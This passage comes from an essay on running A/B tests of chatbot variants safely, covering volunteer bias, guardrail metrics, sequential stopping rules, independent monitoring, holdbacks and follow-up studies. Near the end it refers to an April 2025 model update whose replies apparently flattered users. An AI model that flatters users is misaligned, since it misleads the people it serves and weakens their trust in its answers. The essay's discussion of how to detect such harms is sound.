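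Random assignment still makes the comparison between volunteers fair, but people who don't volunteer may react differently. Suppose a variant harms 2% of all users, and these people are half as likely as others to volunteer. Only about 1% of volunteers will then be susceptible, so the average harm per volunteer will be about half the average across all users. By the standard sample-size formula, the company would need about four times as many participants to detect the harm as it would in a test on all users.

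Companies can partly correct for the differences between volunteers and other users. They know how all their customers use the product, so they can check how volunteers differ and give more weight to results from the kinds of users who seldom volunteer. They can't correct for differences they haven't recorded, such as loneliness.

An unannounced test reaches more typical users but usually measures only what they do. For the warmer chatbot, the company could begin with volunteers and ask them how they feel. If they get worse, it should drop the variant. If they don't, that is limited evidence of safety, and the next step is a small, closely monitored test on other users.

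### Watching the test while it runs

The company should start with a small share of users and add more in stages, so that a severe and common problem affects few people before someone notices it. Polonioli and colleagues recommend ethical guardrail metrics alongside metrics that protect the business. For a chatbot, these ethical metrics could include the share of users who show signs of crisis or emotional reliance, the time spent by the heaviest 1% of users, and answers to a short survey on mood and loneliness.

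The usual rule is that a variant passes a guardrail unless it is significantly worse than the existing version. This rule is weak for rare harms because most tests are too small to detect them. It is safer to decide in advance how large an increase would be unacceptable and release the variant only if the data rules out an increase that big. With 100,000 users per group and 70 crises in each, the 95% confidence interval would include a rise of about a third. Ruling out a rise of a tenth would take about 1.1 million users per group. Few companies can run a test that large, so most also need to track more common warning signs and keep counting crises after release.

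A team that wants to stop a harmful test early has to check the data repeatedly, and each check is another chance for random variation to look like harm. If the team checks ten times at even intervals and stops as soon as a result passes the usual 5% significance threshold, it will raise a false alarm about 19% of the time.

Sequential testing solves this by using a threshold that allows for repeated looks. One version works like a bet. Suppose the two groups are the same size and the team fears that the warmer chatbot doubles the rate of crises. If it does, two thirds of crises will occur in the new version's group. If the versions are equally safe, half will. The team starts with a score of $L = 1$ and updates it after every crisis:

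$$L \leftarrow \begin{cases} \dfrac{2/3}{1/2}\,L = \tfrac{4}{3}L & \text{if the user had the new version} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1/3}{1/2}\,L = \tfrac{2}{3}L & \text{if the user had the existing version} \end{cases}$$

If the versions are equally safe, the score $L$ is as likely to rise by a third as to fall by a third, so on average it stays the same, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with \$1 and can't go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching \$20, however long the game lasts. So if the team stops the test when $L$ reaches 20, its risk of a false alarm is at most 5%, even if it checks the score after every crisis.

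If the rate has doubled from 0.07% to 0.14%, this takes about 55 crises on average. With 100,000 users per group, they would occur within about the first two days of a one-week test. A smaller increase takes much longer to detect. If the rate rose by only a fifth, the multipliers would be 12/11 and 10/11, and the team would need more than 700 crises, nearly five times as many as the test would produce in a week.

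The team can also set the threshold according to how serious each mistake would be. Missing a harm to users is much worse than a false alarm, which makes the company drop a variant it might have liked. If the team stops the test when $L$ reaches 5, it accepts a false-alarm risk of up to 20% and detects a doubling in about one day.

In large medical trials, an independent monitoring board often makes these decisions. Its doctors and statisticians see the results for each group while the people running the trial do not. In 2002, such a board recommended ending a trial of combined hormone therapy in 16,608 American women after about five of its planned eight and a half years, because the number of breast cancers had crossed a limit chosen in advance.

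A product team, by contrast, often watches its own test and has a reason to hope that the variant wins. A company could give a few people outside that team the guardrail results and the power to stop the test. Many A/B tests last only a week or so, so this group couldn't meet every few months like a medical board. Software would have to pause the test automatically when a guardrail result crossed its limit, and the group would then decide whether to resume. The group should also see individual cases, since one dangerous conversation can justify a pause before the statistics show a problem. Velez and colleagues built a system that alerted them instantly to unsafe exchanges so that they could respond.

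### Safer holdbacks

After its holdback, TikTok's reviewers recommended small control groups and a limit of a week. The group size needed depends on what the company wants to measure. Suppose five feeds in 1,000 consist mostly of sad videos and a safeguard halves that number. By the standard formula, a test with about 9,400 users per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the change. TikTok's holdback was about 1,600 times that size. A company needs millions of people only if it wants to detect a tiny effect on something like daily use.

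In a staggered release, the company gives the safeguard to a random half of its users a week before the rest and compares the two halves during that week. This avoids a long holdback, because nobody waits more than a week. The comparison ends when the second half gets the safeguard, so slow effects remain unknown. To measure those, the company could ask adult volunteers to go without the safeguard for longer.

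The company should also end the test once the benefit is clear. Sequential testing can be used to detect benefits as well as harms. A trial of aspirin in about 22,000 American doctors ended early in the late 1980s, largely because those who took it were having 44% fewer heart attacks. Trials that stop early for benefit tend to overestimate it, because they are more likely to stop when chance has made the results look better. If a safeguard has little downside for users, this matters less than giving the control group the safeguard sooner.

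Anyone in the control group who shows signs of distress should get the feature being tested immediately, and the company should count each such case in the results. Nobody who turns on a safety tool should get a dummy version. A company that wants to measure the effect of a reset button could tell users that the reset will take effect within three days, then choose each user's delay at random within that limit. Users would know they were still waiting and could take other steps in the meantime.

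### After the test

A week is too short to detect some effects. In the study of people who gave up AI, the two-week group felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the control group, but only at the follow-up two weeks after the experiment. According to the MIT Media Lab, using voice conversations in OpenAI and MIT's four-week trial of ChatGPT was associated with better wellbeing when use was brief and worse wellbeing when people used them for long periods each day.

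Long studies lose participants, though. Only 442 of the 625 people answered that follow-up survey, and *Living with AI Companions* lost an even larger share over a year. Those who leave may be doing worst, or they may have recovered and lost interest. A company can reduce the problem by paying people to answer and by contacting those who have stopped using the product. It also has to keep some people on the old version during the follow-up, because once everyone has the warmer chatbot, comparing the original groups shows only the effect of getting it a few weeks sooner.

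The last safeguard is to let a warning from staff block a release even when the metrics look good. OpenAI promised this after the April 2025 update, but outsiders can't tell whether it has kept the promise. Testers are sometimes wrong, though, and a company that gave each of them a veto might release very little.

A warning from testers could instead delay the release until someone has measured what they are worried about. This need not take long. OpenAI could probably have settled the question within days by scoring a few hundred of HH's replies for flattery and comparing them with the old model's, as it later did when it tested GPT-5.
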